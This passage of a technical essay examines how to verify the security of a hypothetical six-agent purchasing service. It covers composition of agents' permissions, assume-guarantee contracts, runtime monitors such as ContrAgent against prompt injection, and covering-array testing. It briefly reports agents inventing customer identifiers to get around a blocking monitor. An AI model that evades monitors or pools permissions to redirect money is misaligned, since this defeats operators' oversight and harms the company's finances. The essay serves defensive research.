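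Feedback is just as hard to avoid, since Anderson calls it pervasive in real systems. In the purchasing service, the coordination agent instructs the other five agents and receives their results, so it is in a feedback loop with each of them. Tools that check programs for leaks do not remove the problem either. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that two programs can each meet the condition that several practical tools enforce and still be insecure when they run in parallel.

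An upgrade can also break noninterference without adding any new behaviour, because noninterference is a property of the whole set of possible runs. No single run can show whether it holds. Suppose the negotiation agent may open with any price, whatever its ceiling, so its opening offer reveals nothing. A new version always opens 20 per cent below the ceiling. The old version could have made any of the same offers, but a seller who knows the new pattern can calculate the ceiling. McLean shows in general that removing possible behaviours can destroy secrecy, so a company that checks an upgrade only for new kinds of behaviour would miss this leak.

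The purchasing service's payment property is easier in this respect, because a complete and genuine record of one run shows whether money went to an unapproved account. For properties of single runs, McLean points to Abadi and Lamport's composition principle for deriving a claim about the whole system from specifications of its parts, each of which includes the part's assumptions about its surroundings. Contracts between agents rest on the same idea.

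### Security in unknown surroundings

Cryptographers have a definition of security under which a protocol stays secure when connected to other systems, even ones nobody considered when checking it. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) compares a protocol, a set of programs that exchange messages, with an ideal process. In the ideal process, everyone gives their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, which computes the results and returns them. The protocol is secure if any damage an attacker can do to it is damage an attacker could also do in the ideal process.

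To make this exact, Canetti adds a program called the environment, which represents everything outside the protocol, including its users, other protocols and their attackers. The environment interacts with either the real protocol and a real attacker or the ideal process and a simulated attacker, then guesses which. The protocol is secure if, for every real attacker, there is a simulated one for which every environment guesses at most negligibly better than chance.

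An earlier definition let the environment act only before the protocol started and after it finished. Some natural protocols meet that definition but are insecure when just two copies run at once under a coordinated attack. Canetti's definition lets the environment and the attacker exchange information after every message, so the test includes the circular flows that cause the problem in McCullough's example. This makes it possible to prove a composition theorem. If a larger system is secure when it uses the ideal process as a component, it stays secure when the real protocol replaces that component, however many copies run at once. The first version of the paper, Canetti (2000), showed that protocols meeting this definition exist for practically any cryptographic task if messages arrive in synchronised rounds and attackers control only a minority of the participants.

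To use the theorem, somebody must write the ideal process as an exact program. For payments this looks feasible, because the trusted party would only have to enforce the register of approved accounts. But nobody can write an exact program for an ideal negotiator. The company would also have to prove that a real agent's free-form messages were no more useful to an attacker than the ideal negotiator's. Even for cryptographic protocols, Canetti describes simplicity, expressive power and faithfulness to real attacks as "often at odds". The purchasing agents also share notes, and components that share state need extensions of the theorem that Canetti leaves to other papers.

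### Permissions that are dangerous only in combination

Two approved systems can also break a policy without feedback. Anderson describes military rules under which certain systems could handle either Unclassified to Secret or Confidential to Top Secret data, but no system could handle Unclassified and Top Secret data together. Connecting one system of each kind at the Secret level creates a combined system that handles both, which the rules forbid.

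*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general model of such failures. The model has a finite set of capabilities, such as querying a database or sending a payment, and a set of rules. A rule fires only when every capability in its set of preconditions S is present, and then adds every capability in its set of results T.

The closure of a set of capabilities is every capability that can eventually follow from it. To compute it, start with the set, apply every rule whose preconditions are present, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

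Spera's counterexample uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and a single rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because the rule requires both capabilities, so the closure of each set is just the set itself. The combined set {u₁, u₂} is unsafe because its closure, {u₁, u₂, f}, contains f.

In the purchasing service, suppose u₁ is permission to change a supplier's bank details in the company's records, u₂ is permission to release payments to the account on record, and f is the ability to redirect the company's money. If the coordination agent has only u₁ and the payment agent has only u₂, each passes a check on its own, but together they can send the company's money to any account. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes the same point about skills, add-ons that extend what an agent can do: vetting them one at a time misses unsafe behaviour that arises only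 when they are combined.

If every rule had a single precondition, agents that are secure alone would also be secure together. Anything two agents could reach together, one of them could already reach alone, so checking each agent individually would be enough.

Checking agents in pairs is not enough either, because three agents can be insecure together even when every pair is safe. Suppose the company trusts its own agents to redirect money and only forbids outsiders from doing so. The search agent reads outside text, the coordination agent edits supplier records, and the payment agent releases payments. An outsider can change supplier details through the first two agents, but needs all three to redirect money.

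### Checking a coalition

Spera calls an unsafe set of capabilities minimal if removing any one of them makes the set safe. A coalition of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it identifies which combinations of permissions the company needs to prevent.

Computing a closure takes little time. For each rule, the program keeps a count of missing preconditions, lowers it each time one is met, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. The running time is proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of preconditions in any rule. With 10,000 capabilities and 50,000 rules of up to four preconditions each, that is about 210,000 steps, which take well under a second on a laptop.

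Every subset of a safe set is also safe, so the company may not have to check all 15,625 combinations of configurations separately. It can pool every permission that any of the five configurations gives any of the six agents, and compute one closure. If the closure contains nothing forbidden, every combination is safe in the model. If it contains something forbidden, the company must check smaller sets, because the combination of permissions responsible may never occur in practice.

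Checking whether a given set of capabilities is a minimal unsafe set is quick. For a set of ten, it is enough to compute the closure of the full set and of each of the ten sets left by removing one capability, which takes 11 quick computations. Spera also states that this problem is coNP-complete, which would make it one of the hardest problems for which a "no" answer is quick to verify. The claim cannot be right unless P equals NP, which very few computer scientists believe.

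Spera's proof relies on the hardness of a problem about minimal transversals. A transversal is a selection containing at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if no member can be dropped. But it is easy to test whether a given selection is a minimal transversal. *Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension* (Mary, 2024) describes the well-known open problem, which is to decide whether a list contains all the minimal transversals. Even that problem has an algorithm fast enough that the problem is unlikely to be coNP-complete.

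Listing every minimal unsafe set can still be infeasible because there may be too many. Suppose 20 intermediate capabilities together unlock a forbidden one, and each intermediate has two permissions of its own, either of which is enough to supply it. This system has only 61 capabilities and 41 rules but more than three billion minimal unsafe sets. The company would need the full list to know every dangerous combination in advance, but it can check the population it actually runs by computing a single closure over the pooled capabilities.

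### Knowing the rules

Joint preconditions are common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 task records from two public benchmarks in which software combines several tools, and found joint preconditions in 383 (42.6 per cent). The share was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench. An automated rule labelled the records. Two people checked a tenth of the ToolBench sample and agreed well, but the rule could still be over- or undercounting, and results for two further benchmarks were pending. Most of these joint preconditions are harmless. For example, a travel service needs a customer's profile and the available flights and hotels before it can find the best price. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often a combination produces something that anybody would forbid.

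Spera concedes that the mathematics is classical. Logicians have long known that rules of the form "if a and b, then c" behave this way, and security researchers have studied attacks that combine privileges for decades. Spera's contribution is to apply this to AI agents. There is a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and a provisional patent covers the method. The title also claims too much, because the theorem shows only that one kind of individual check, on what each agent can reach alone, does not carry over to the group. Other properties of individual parts, such as separability and Canetti's definition, do carry over.

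The model also assumes that agents pool everything they can do. It therefore treats as unsafe the common practice of having one employee edit supplier records and another release payments, because the two could redirect money if they worked together. Companies separate these duties because collusion between two people is hard to arrange. Whether separation protects the purchasing service depends on how easily one agent can influence another, for example through a message or a shared note. The model also cannot represent a safeguard that an agent adds. In the model, removing capabilities never makes a set less safe, so removing the audit agent could only appear neutral or beneficial.

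The biggest difficulty is writing down the rules. For conventional software, an engineer can often read them from the documentation. But the negotiation agent, which has no permission to edit supplier records, can tell the coordination agent that a supplier has changed banks and ask it to update the record. Whether the rules should count this as a way for the negotiation agent to edit records depends on how the coordination agent responds, and so on its model, version, instructions and memory. If the company adds such a rule for every pair of agents that exchange messages, the closure will show that nearly every agent can reach nearly everything, and most of its warnings will be false. Without these rules, a clean result is only weak evidence that the system is secure.

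Recorded runs could in principle reveal the rules. In the abstract, Spera gives the number of runs needed as on the order of n²ᵏ/ε, where n is the number of capabilities, k is the number of preconditions in a rule, and ε is the tolerated error. For 50 capabilities, two preconditions and an error of 1 per cent, that is about 625 million runs, ignoring constant factors. But later in the paper, Spera lists the number needed as an open question. It is also an open question how to handle rules that fire only some of the time, as any rule about persuading a language model would.

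### Heterogeneous attacks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "heterogeneous attacks" for attacks in which agents combine different abilities to get past safeguards. The agents may specialise in different tasks or have access to different systems and information, and some may lack safeguards that others have. Swarm attacks, by contrast, rely on numbers, as when thousands of machines flood a website with requests. The paper cites preliminary evidence for heterogeneous attacks from an experiment on combined models. It also notes that it is hard to work out who is responsible for a breach in a mixed network, which delays defence and recovery.

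Spera's model fits differences in access well, because each agent brings permissions that the others lack. It fits differences in safeguards less well, because a list of permissions doesn't show what each agent is willing to do. An agent that refuses a harmful request may still carry out a harmless-looking part of it, and a less guarded agent may do the rest.

In Spera's model, agents that are safe alone can be dangerous together only if their capabilities differ. Copies of an agent add no new capabilities, so a check on one covers any number of them. Giving all six of the company's agents the same permissions still wouldn't help, because each would then need to be able to edit supplier records and release payments, and would fail the check on its own. Real copies can also do things together that the model doesn't capture. Anderson's device leaks its secret when connected to itself, and ten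 copies of a payment agent, each with a daily limit of $1,000, can send $10,000 a day.

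## Contracts that let checks on single agents support a claim about the whole

A check on one agent can support a claim about the whole population if the checker states what the agent needs from its surroundings and somebody confirms that the surroundings provide it. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and it is standard for conventional programs that run concurrently. In 2026, several groups tried to apply it to AI agents.

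### The form of a contract

A contract consists of an assumption about an agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For the payment agent, the assumption might be that only the finance department can add accounts to the approved register, and the guarantee might be that the agent pays only accounts on the register. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which an agent meets its contract if, in every run it can produce, either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. An agent whose assumption can never hold therefore meets its contract whatever it does, so somebody must also check that the assumption can hold.

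Spera's two agents were each safe alone but unsafe together. They passed their checks because each check ignored what the other agent could do. A contract states how each agent's safety depends on the other as an explicit assumption, which the company can examine.

The composition principle that McLean recommended for properties of single runs comes from Abadi and Lamport's *Composing Specifications* (1993). The principle requires each agent to keep its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, which a check on that agent can establish. The guarantees together must imply the property the company wants for the whole. They must also make every agent's assumption true, given whatever the company assumes about the outside world. No check on a single agent can establish the last two requirements, which need one argument about how all the agents fit together.

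### Circular assumptions

If agents send messages in both directions, each one's assumption may depend on the other's guarantee, which makes the reasoning circular. Suppose the payment agent will eventually pay an invoice if the audit agent eventually confirms it, and the audit agent will eventually confirm the invoice if the payment agent eventually pays it. Both can wait for ever without breaking their contracts, so the contracts do not show that the payment agent will ever pay. *A Logical View of Composition* describes the simple two-party rule as unsound in general, but sound under some further conditions when both guarantees are safety properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so any violation happens at a definite moment.

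Two agents' contracts can rely on each other without circular reasoning if each guarantee depends only on what the agent has already received. Suppose account numbers from outside must carry the label "unverified" until the finance department approves them. The negotiation and coordination agents write to each other, and each guarantees to send no unapproved number without the label as long as it has received none. If either agent ever sent such a number, there would be a first time. Just before then, neither agent would have received one, so the sender's contract would have ruled out the message. By induction over the steps of a run, neither agent ever sends an unapproved number without the label.

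The induction works only if the contract handles time correctly. Abadi and Lamport's first version required only that the guarantee hold in any run in which the assumption holds. Under that wording, the payment agent could pay a false account on Monday and still meet its contract if somebody tampered with the register on Tuesday, because the assumption would be false for the run as a whole. Their *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) rules this out by requiring the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. The extra step also means that two agents cannot break their guarantees at the same moment and each still meet its contract because the other failed.

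Researchers now use circular contracts for agents that learn by trial and error. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent has an obligation written as a safety property and may assume that all the others meet theirs. Together, the obligations must imply the whole team's safety goal.

The method has limits even where it is sound. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several circular rules cannot prove every true property of a combined system, and gives a rule that can. A proof may therefore fail because of the rule used, even if the system has the property. Lamport became sceptical of the whole approach and subtitled *Composition* "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". A single proof about the complete system can be shorter than a set of contracts and an argument joining them, but the purchasing company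 would have to redo it whenever any agent changed.

### Contracts for the purchasing service

Suppose the bank's software does not check accounts, so the company must rely on its agents. All six receive the labelling contract, which requires an agent to label every unapproved account number it writes, provided that every unapproved number it has received from the other agents or read in the shared notes was labelled. The intake, search and negotiation agents must also label the unapproved numbers they receive from staff, web pages and sellers. The payment agent also guarantees never to pay a labelled number.

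The argument about their connection must then show that account numbers reach the payment agent only through these agents and their notes, that only the finance department can remove a label, and that nobody else can write to the notes. If all this is true, no money goes to an unapproved account.

Checking each of the 120 conditions in each of the 6 roles takes 720 checks, while checking every population state would take about 3 trillion. A seventh agent adds 120 checks. If one of the four models gets a new version, each role gains 15 conditions, which adds 90 checks, while the number of population states grows by about 3 trillion.

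A check takes much more than one test, because it has to cover every input the assumption allows, including unlimited free text, and output that varies from run to run. The 720 is the number of claims that need evidence, and some may be very hard to support.

Contaminated memory also causes a problem in 40 of the 120 conditions in each role, or 240 of the 720. If the contaminated note is an unlabelled account number, the agent's assumption about memory is false from the start, so the agent passes the check whatever it does. The company can try to show that nobody can plant such a note, or it can drop the assumption and require agents to distrust their notes as they would a web page. Dropping the assumption gives more protection, but fewer agents will meet the contract.

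### Replacing one agent without rechecking the rest

A new contract refines an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Any agent that meets the new contract can then replace one that met the old contract without invalidating the argument about the connection. An upgraded payment agent that needs account numbers in a special format assumes more than its predecessor did, so the company would have to recheck the agents that write to it.

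Abadi and Lamport's *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* shows why this saves work. In its example, one process controls a number a and another controls b. To prove that a more detailed version of the first process still does its job, it is enough to assume that b stays fixed while a is larger than b, without knowing how the second process works. In bigger systems, such an assumption can be much simpler than a full description of the other process.

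Refinement preserves properties of single runs, such as the payment property, but an upgrade that is a refinement can still break the secrecy of the negotiation agent's price ceiling in the way McLean described.

Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, apply contracts to teams whose members have different abilities. They describe a team's task as a graph of events, such as pressing a plate that opens a gate. A contract covers one or more events and sets a time limit and a minimum probability of success for each, along with what should happen next. Klukas and Neary prove that a broad class of these graphs can be split into three-state machines, one for each event, that together reproduce the original task exactly. They also prove that if two agents each meet their own contract, together they meet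 the combined contract, so a different agent can take over an event if it meets the same requirements.

The experiments used simple grid worlds and no language models. In one, a chess king, knight and rook had to open gates in a maze. After about 940,000 training steps, the king pressed one of the plates in only 1 per cent of trials, so the algorithm chose another route and later assigned two events on that route to the knight. In three other grid worlds, with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in every final evaluation. Competing methods took 7 to 11 times as long to train in a small timing test, but they also used a different learning algorithm, so contracts may not explain the gap.

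These contracts guarantee a probability of success from the worst possible starting position. The experiments estimated this probability from 128 trials with sampled starting positions, which Klukas and Neary say does not certify the worst case. Their theory also assumes that only one event is under way at a time and that idle agents affect nothing. In the purchasing service, an idle search agent may have left a note that the payment agent will read next week, so the proof does not apply there.

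### Guarantees that hold most of the time

Because their output is partly random, few agents will keep a guarantee without exception. Suppose each of the six agents breaks its guarantee in at most 0.1 per cent of tasks while its assumption holds. If a task ends in a payment to an unapproved account, some agent must have been the first to break its guarantee. Until then all the others had kept theirs, so that agent's assumption still held, and the failure falls within its 0.1 per cent. The probability that this happens to at least one agent is therefore

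P(false payment) ≤ 6 × 0.1% = 0.6%.

This is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The events need not be independent, which matters because six agents running on one model may well fail on the same tasks. If their failures were independent, the figure would fall only to 0.599 per cent. If the six agents always failed together, the true rate would be 0.1 per cent. For a company that makes 10,000 purchases a year, 0.6 per cent still allows an average of 60 false payments a year.

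The calculation is no longer valid if something outside the contracts makes an assumption false. If an attacker adds an unlabelled account number to the shared notes, no agent has broken its guarantee, but the payment agent's assumption is false, and its contract doesn't limit how often it pays that account. If such notes affected 5 per cent of tasks, the best available bound would be 5.6 per cent. A note that stays in the shared memory could affect every later task, leaving no useful bound.

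If the search agent itself omits the label, the 0.6 per cent already covers the failure. But the 0.1 per cent has to hold for the tasks the agents receive, including those an attacker has designed. In Dziemian and colleagues' hijacking competition, even the most robust model was hijacked in 0.5 per cent of attempts. The two rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to doubt that 0.1 per cent is realistic under attack.

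*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound for three layers of checks around one agent, where each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In its example, a nurse asks a care robot to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. The second checks whether the robot may work in the conditions it finds, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls movement and force while the robot acts.

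Bensalem and colleagues assign the layers illustrative success rates of 95, 90 and 92 per cent. The failure rates add up to 23 per cent, so the robot is safe in at least 77 per cent of tasks. Knowing how often each layer works when the earlier ones have worked allows a better figure. With assumed values for these rates, it is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7 per cent.

Not all their formulas are safe to use. One adds back the cases in which two layers fail together and gives 83.0 per cent. It is presented as a lower bound, but the exact formula in the same table gives 82.6 per cent. The first formula is an upper bound because it omits a correction for cases in which all three layers fail, so using it for certification could overstate safety. The 85.7 per cent figure also comes from an exact formula and should equal 82.6 per cent, but the two differ because the illustrative inputs are inconsistent.

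None of these figures was measured on a working system, and the 90 per cent for the second layer is based on the assumption that nobody is attacking it. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which language models without a dedicated checker missed 12.24 per cent of requests outside their permitted domain, and 70.72 per cent when the requests were adversarially altered. Their proof that three layers are the minimum starts from three requirements that already place each kind of check at a different time, so the conclusion follows almost directly.

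Bensalem and colleagues note that if somebody replaces the model, the structure of the contracts stays the same but every probability must be measured again. They also note that the architecture covers only one agent. To extend it to several, they would add a layer that traces every instruction in a message back to a verified human. They also propose contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly false, which would reduce the effect of contamination. Such contracts require a measure of how far apart two behaviours are, and nobody has a suitable one for language.

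### Enforcing a guarantee outside the model

The company does not need to estimate a failure rate for an agent that cannot break its guarantee. If the bank's software enforces the register, the payment agent's guarantee depends only on the agent's configuration, not on which model is installed, so it needs 5 checks instead of 120. If the company could enforce all six guarantees this way, it would need 30 checks instead of 720. Those checks would be enough only if the enforcing software were correct and every action passed through it.

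Software can enforce the labelling contract too. It attaches "unverified" to whatever arrives from outside and to everything an agent writes after reading it, without relying on the model to do so. Xiao and colleagues list Progent, CaMeL, RTBAS and Fides as systems that track data and privileges through a run to stop prompt injection and data theft. Under strict tracking, though, nearly everything the coordination agent writes after reading one web page would carry the label, and a human would have to clear many harmless orders.

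Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, enforces contracts on the sequence of an agent's tool calls, the requests through which it acts on other software. A contract might forbid a refund before approval, or any refund above $42. ContrAgent turns each contract into a small state machine that checks every proposed call and blocks those that would break the guarantee. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety guarantees whose assumption holds, an ideal monitor reaches the same verdict during a run as it would from the complete record. The implemented monitor never reports a false violation of the contract's formula, but it can detect a real one late, which matters if the call sends money.

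They tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven domains, with an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

After a switch to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, written rules blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. The share of tasks completed fell from 90 to 68 per cent. This is direct evidence that a guarantee can still hold when the model changes, although both models come from the same family.

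The same contracts did less well in a broader test, in which Xiao and colleagues applied them to recorded runs from 23 models and caught 75.1 per cent of 5,435 unsafe runs. The share ranged from 54.7 to 100 per cent depending on the model, although the 100 per cent figures rest on very few runs. ContrAgent missed unsafe runs because the contracts did not cover some of the ways in which agents went wrong, not because it misread the runs. So a rule can hold on every model but catch a larger share of unsafe behaviour on some models than on others.

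In tests with recorded prompt injections on 22 models, ContrAgent cut the attack success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. It identified legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company would have to replace with its own rules. Attackers also had no chance to adapt to it. In 82 per cent of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, for example because the attack only changed its written reply. In the rest, the agent misused legitimate values. ContrAgent compares values but does not track information that a model has reworded, which is a serious gap for agents that summarise one another's messages. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of its software.

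Enforcement of this kind cannot evaluate meaning. It can stop a payment to an unknown account, but the negotiation agent could still hint at its price ceiling in a polite message, and the payment agent could still pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. It also cannot detect whether a misleading summary has led the finance department to approve a false account.

Blocking an action can also leave the task undone. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with two open-weight models in which a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get around the monitor. Nobody has replicated those figures, and ContrAgent's 90 per cent shows that enforcement need not reduce task completion so much. Another system,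 Agent-C, replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one, and raised GPT-5's task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Although an unfinished purchase is not a security breach, the company will be tempted to switch off a monitor that stops most purchases.

### What contracts cannot yet express

Contracts need exact statements, but people instruct agents in ordinary language. If the translation between the two is wrong, a checker can approve an unsafe system. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the main bottleneck. In one benchmark, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations into a formal planning language were grammatically valid, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2 per cent. In a different test, 44.4 per cent of translations into temporal logic were correct without human help, and 86.11 per cent were correct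 when a person could resolve ambiguities.

Some properties are harder to specify than others. An engineer can write "pay only accounts on the register" by hand in a line or two, and this rule doesn't restrict how the agent talks. "Do not reveal the price ceiling" is far harder to specify, because a seller could infer the ceiling from a hesitation or a pattern of offers. Assumptions also vary in how easily they can be checked. Software can check that a message came from the coordination agent, but not that the message is free of manipulation. A contract that assumes messages are free of manipulation may be valid but useless, because nobody can tell when it applies.

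Dantas and colleagues also found no general framework for combining checks across arbitrary arrangements of agents, and they list contracts between agents as a direction for research. Their main search ended in May 2026, and a later check found 11 relevant studies that it had missed, so the finding is not conclusive. However, three proposals made that year do not fill the gap. Bensalem and colleagues cover a single agent, Xiao and colleagues leave combining agents' contracts to future work, and Klukas and colleagues let only one event proceed at a time.

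The company can make an argument about its own six agents without a general framework, as long as their arrangement stays fixed. If somebody lets a seller's agent write directly to the payment agent, all 720 checks remain valid, but the argument that combines them fails. In an open marketplace, such links can appear without anybody at the company deciding to add them, and agents arrive with no contract that the company has checked. The company can treat those agents as part of the outside world and assume nothing about them, but its own agents must then keep their guarantees whatever the outside agents send.

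## Testing every small combination of settings with covering arrays

If the company cannot write a contract for some property, or has no software to enforce one, it has to test its agents together. The population has 2.99 × 10¹² possible states, too many to test, but relatively few tests can cover every combination of values for any two or three settings.

### All pairs in four tests

Three of the purchasing service's settings, with two values each, have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values.

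| Test | Search agent's version | Payment agent's version | Payment agent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Ordinary |
| 2 | Old | Current | Contaminated |
| 3 | Current | Old | Contaminated |
| 4 | Current | Current | Ordinary |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of settings. There are 12 pairs in total and each test covers three, so at least four tests are needed. Test 2 will reveal a failure that sends money to the wrong place whenever the search agent is old and the payment agent's memory is contaminated. But if the failure also requires an old payment agent, none of the four tests will trigger it.

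A test set has t-way coverage if every combination of values of any t settings appears in at least one test. A table of tests that achieves this is called a covering array. The table above has 2-way coverage, and 3-way coverage would require all eight possible tests.

### Why extra settings cost so little

When every setting has two possible values, mathematicians know the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of values. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula: N tests are enough for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) settings, where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Four tests are enough for 3 settings, 6 for 10, 14 for 1,000 and 24 for a million.

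Each test is a row in the table, and each setting is a column. Two settings can't have identical columns, because no test would give them different values, or opposite columns, because no test would give them the same value. Adding a test makes every column one entry longer, which nearly doubles the number of usable columns once the table is fairly long. The number of tests therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings.

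The same holds for any fixed t and any fixed number of values v. A random test contains a particular combination of t values with probability 1/vᵗ, so N random tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. With k settings there are C(k, t) × vᵗ combinations, a number that grows only as a power of k. A number of tests proportional to log k is therefore enough to bring the expected number of missed combinations below one. At least one table must then miss none, because otherwise the average would be one or more.

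Raising t takes many more tests, because the table needs at least vᵗ of them. For ten two-valued settings, covering all pairs takes 6 tests. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a table that covers all triples in 13, still far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

### A table for the purchasing service

The service has 24 settings: a model, a version, a configuration and a kind of memory for each of six agents. Any two agents' configurations have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, and each needs its own test, so covering all pairs takes at least 25 tests. Three agents' configurations have 125 combinations, so covering all triples takes at least 125 tests.

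| Settings combined | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,366 | 25 |
| 3 | 85,624 | 125 |
| 4 | 1,552,215 | 625 |
| 5 | 21,340,284 | 3,125 |
| 6 | 231,183,296 | 15,625 |

These are lower bounds, and real tables will usually be longer. *SeqTG* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that generate such tables. For ten settings with five values each, where the lower bound is also 25, the programs produced tables of 42 to 50 tests.

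Covering arrays scale well. Adding a seventh agent multiplies the number of population states by 120, but it raises the number of pairs from 3,366 to 4,613 and leaves the lower bound on the number of tests at 25. Allowing the payment agent to run on a fifth model adds 80 pairs. Five extra tests can cover them all, because each test can use the new model while the other settings cycle through their values.

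The guarantee depends on what the company counts as a setting. The 25-test bound applies when it treats model, version, configuration and memory as separate settings. If it instead treats each agent's whole condition as one setting with 120 values, covering all pairs takes at least 14,400 tests. Those tests would include every combination of any two agents' conditions, so they would cover every failure that depends on up to eight settings of the same two agents. Because "all pairs" can describe either table, the phrase means little without a list of the settings.

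### How programs build the tables

A greedy generator adds one test at a time, looking for one that covers as many uncovered pairs as possible. This is fast, but an early choice can leave pairs that don't fit together in a single test.

Another method is to state the problem as equations and inequalities and give them to an integer-programming solver. Each value of each setting has a variable that is 1 if the test uses that value and 0 if not. The variables for each setting must add up to 1, so that the test uses exactly one value of that setting. Each pair of values also has a variable, which can be 1 only if the test uses both values. The solver then maximises the number of new pairs covered, perhaps giving more weight to pairs from settings with many values, because those pairs are harder to cover by chance.

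Some combinations may be impossible. Suppose the company doesn't allow an old payment agent to have the configuration that holds the bank credential. The solver can enforce this by requiring the two variables to add up to no more than 1. A generator that ignores the rule and deletes offending tests afterwards may leave other pairs untested, because each deleted test also covered 275 other pairs. Rules can also imply further rules. If A requires B and B requires C, no test can contain A without C, and the generator has to work this out or it will look for a test that cannot exist. Serra and colleagues note that even the two-valued problem becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden.

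A table of tests can be correct without being the shortest possible. Yang, Song and colleagues give an example from mobile networks, with four settings of four values each, one forbidden pair and one combination of three values that must appear. Their program produced 21 tests that cover every permitted pair, but 17 are enough. A standard table covers all pairs of four such settings in 16 tests, exactly one of which contains the forbidden pair. Replacing that test with two permitted ones gives 17.

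Yang, Song and colleagues found that two widely used greedy generators, PICT and Jenny, used about 40 per cent of their tests to cover the last 10 per cent of pairs in 100 randomly generated problems. SeqTG is designed to reduce this share by keeping most of PICT's tests and having a solver choose the rest. When it kept 80 per cent, the tables became 2.9 per cent shorter on average and took a median of about an hour and a half to generate. When it kept 90 per cent, they became 1.5 per cent shorter and took about 35 seconds. These savings are small compared with the 40 per cent of tests used on the last pairs. Either most of those tests are unavoidable or SeqTG, which also chooses one test at a time, has much the same weakness as greedy generators.

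A company short of money might stop at 90 per cent coverage. For the purchasing service, this would leave about 337 pairs untested. Many of them would probably be pairs of configurations, because configuration is the setting with the most values. Configurations also determine permissions, so these are bad pairs to leave out.

### How many settings software failures involve

Covering arrays are useful only if most failures depend on few settings. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system under development, and compared them with earlier studies of other software, to find out how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, a microwave oven that fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes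 has a two-condition failure.

In an earlier study of 15 years of medical device recalls, testing all pairs could have detected 97 per cent of the classified flaws. Only three recalls involved more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of documented failures, and none needed more than six. Each system's most complex failure needed between four and six conditions, so Kuhn and colleagues suggested 4-way to 6-way coverage where dependability matters.

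The medical recall records may understate the complexity of failures. Only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and the other 233 may include a larger share of complicated failures, which are harder to diagnose. The browser and server figures have the opposite bias, because the researchers counted doubtful conditions as necessary. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". One of the studies it lists covers network security, and the maximum across all the studies was again four to six conditions.

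Testing only pairs of settings misses too many faults. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence as showing that pairs find over 70 per cent of faults and triples about 90 per cent. Kuhn and colleagues also cite tests of an automated planner that NASA flew on the Deep Space 1 probe, which is probably the closest to an AI agent of the systems they cite. Tests covering all pairs of inputs detected over 80 per cent of two classes of flaws in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

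### Whether agents are similar enough

Nobody seems to have counted how many settings must combine to trigger a security failure in a population of language-model agents. There are reasons to expect the number to be larger than in ordinary software.

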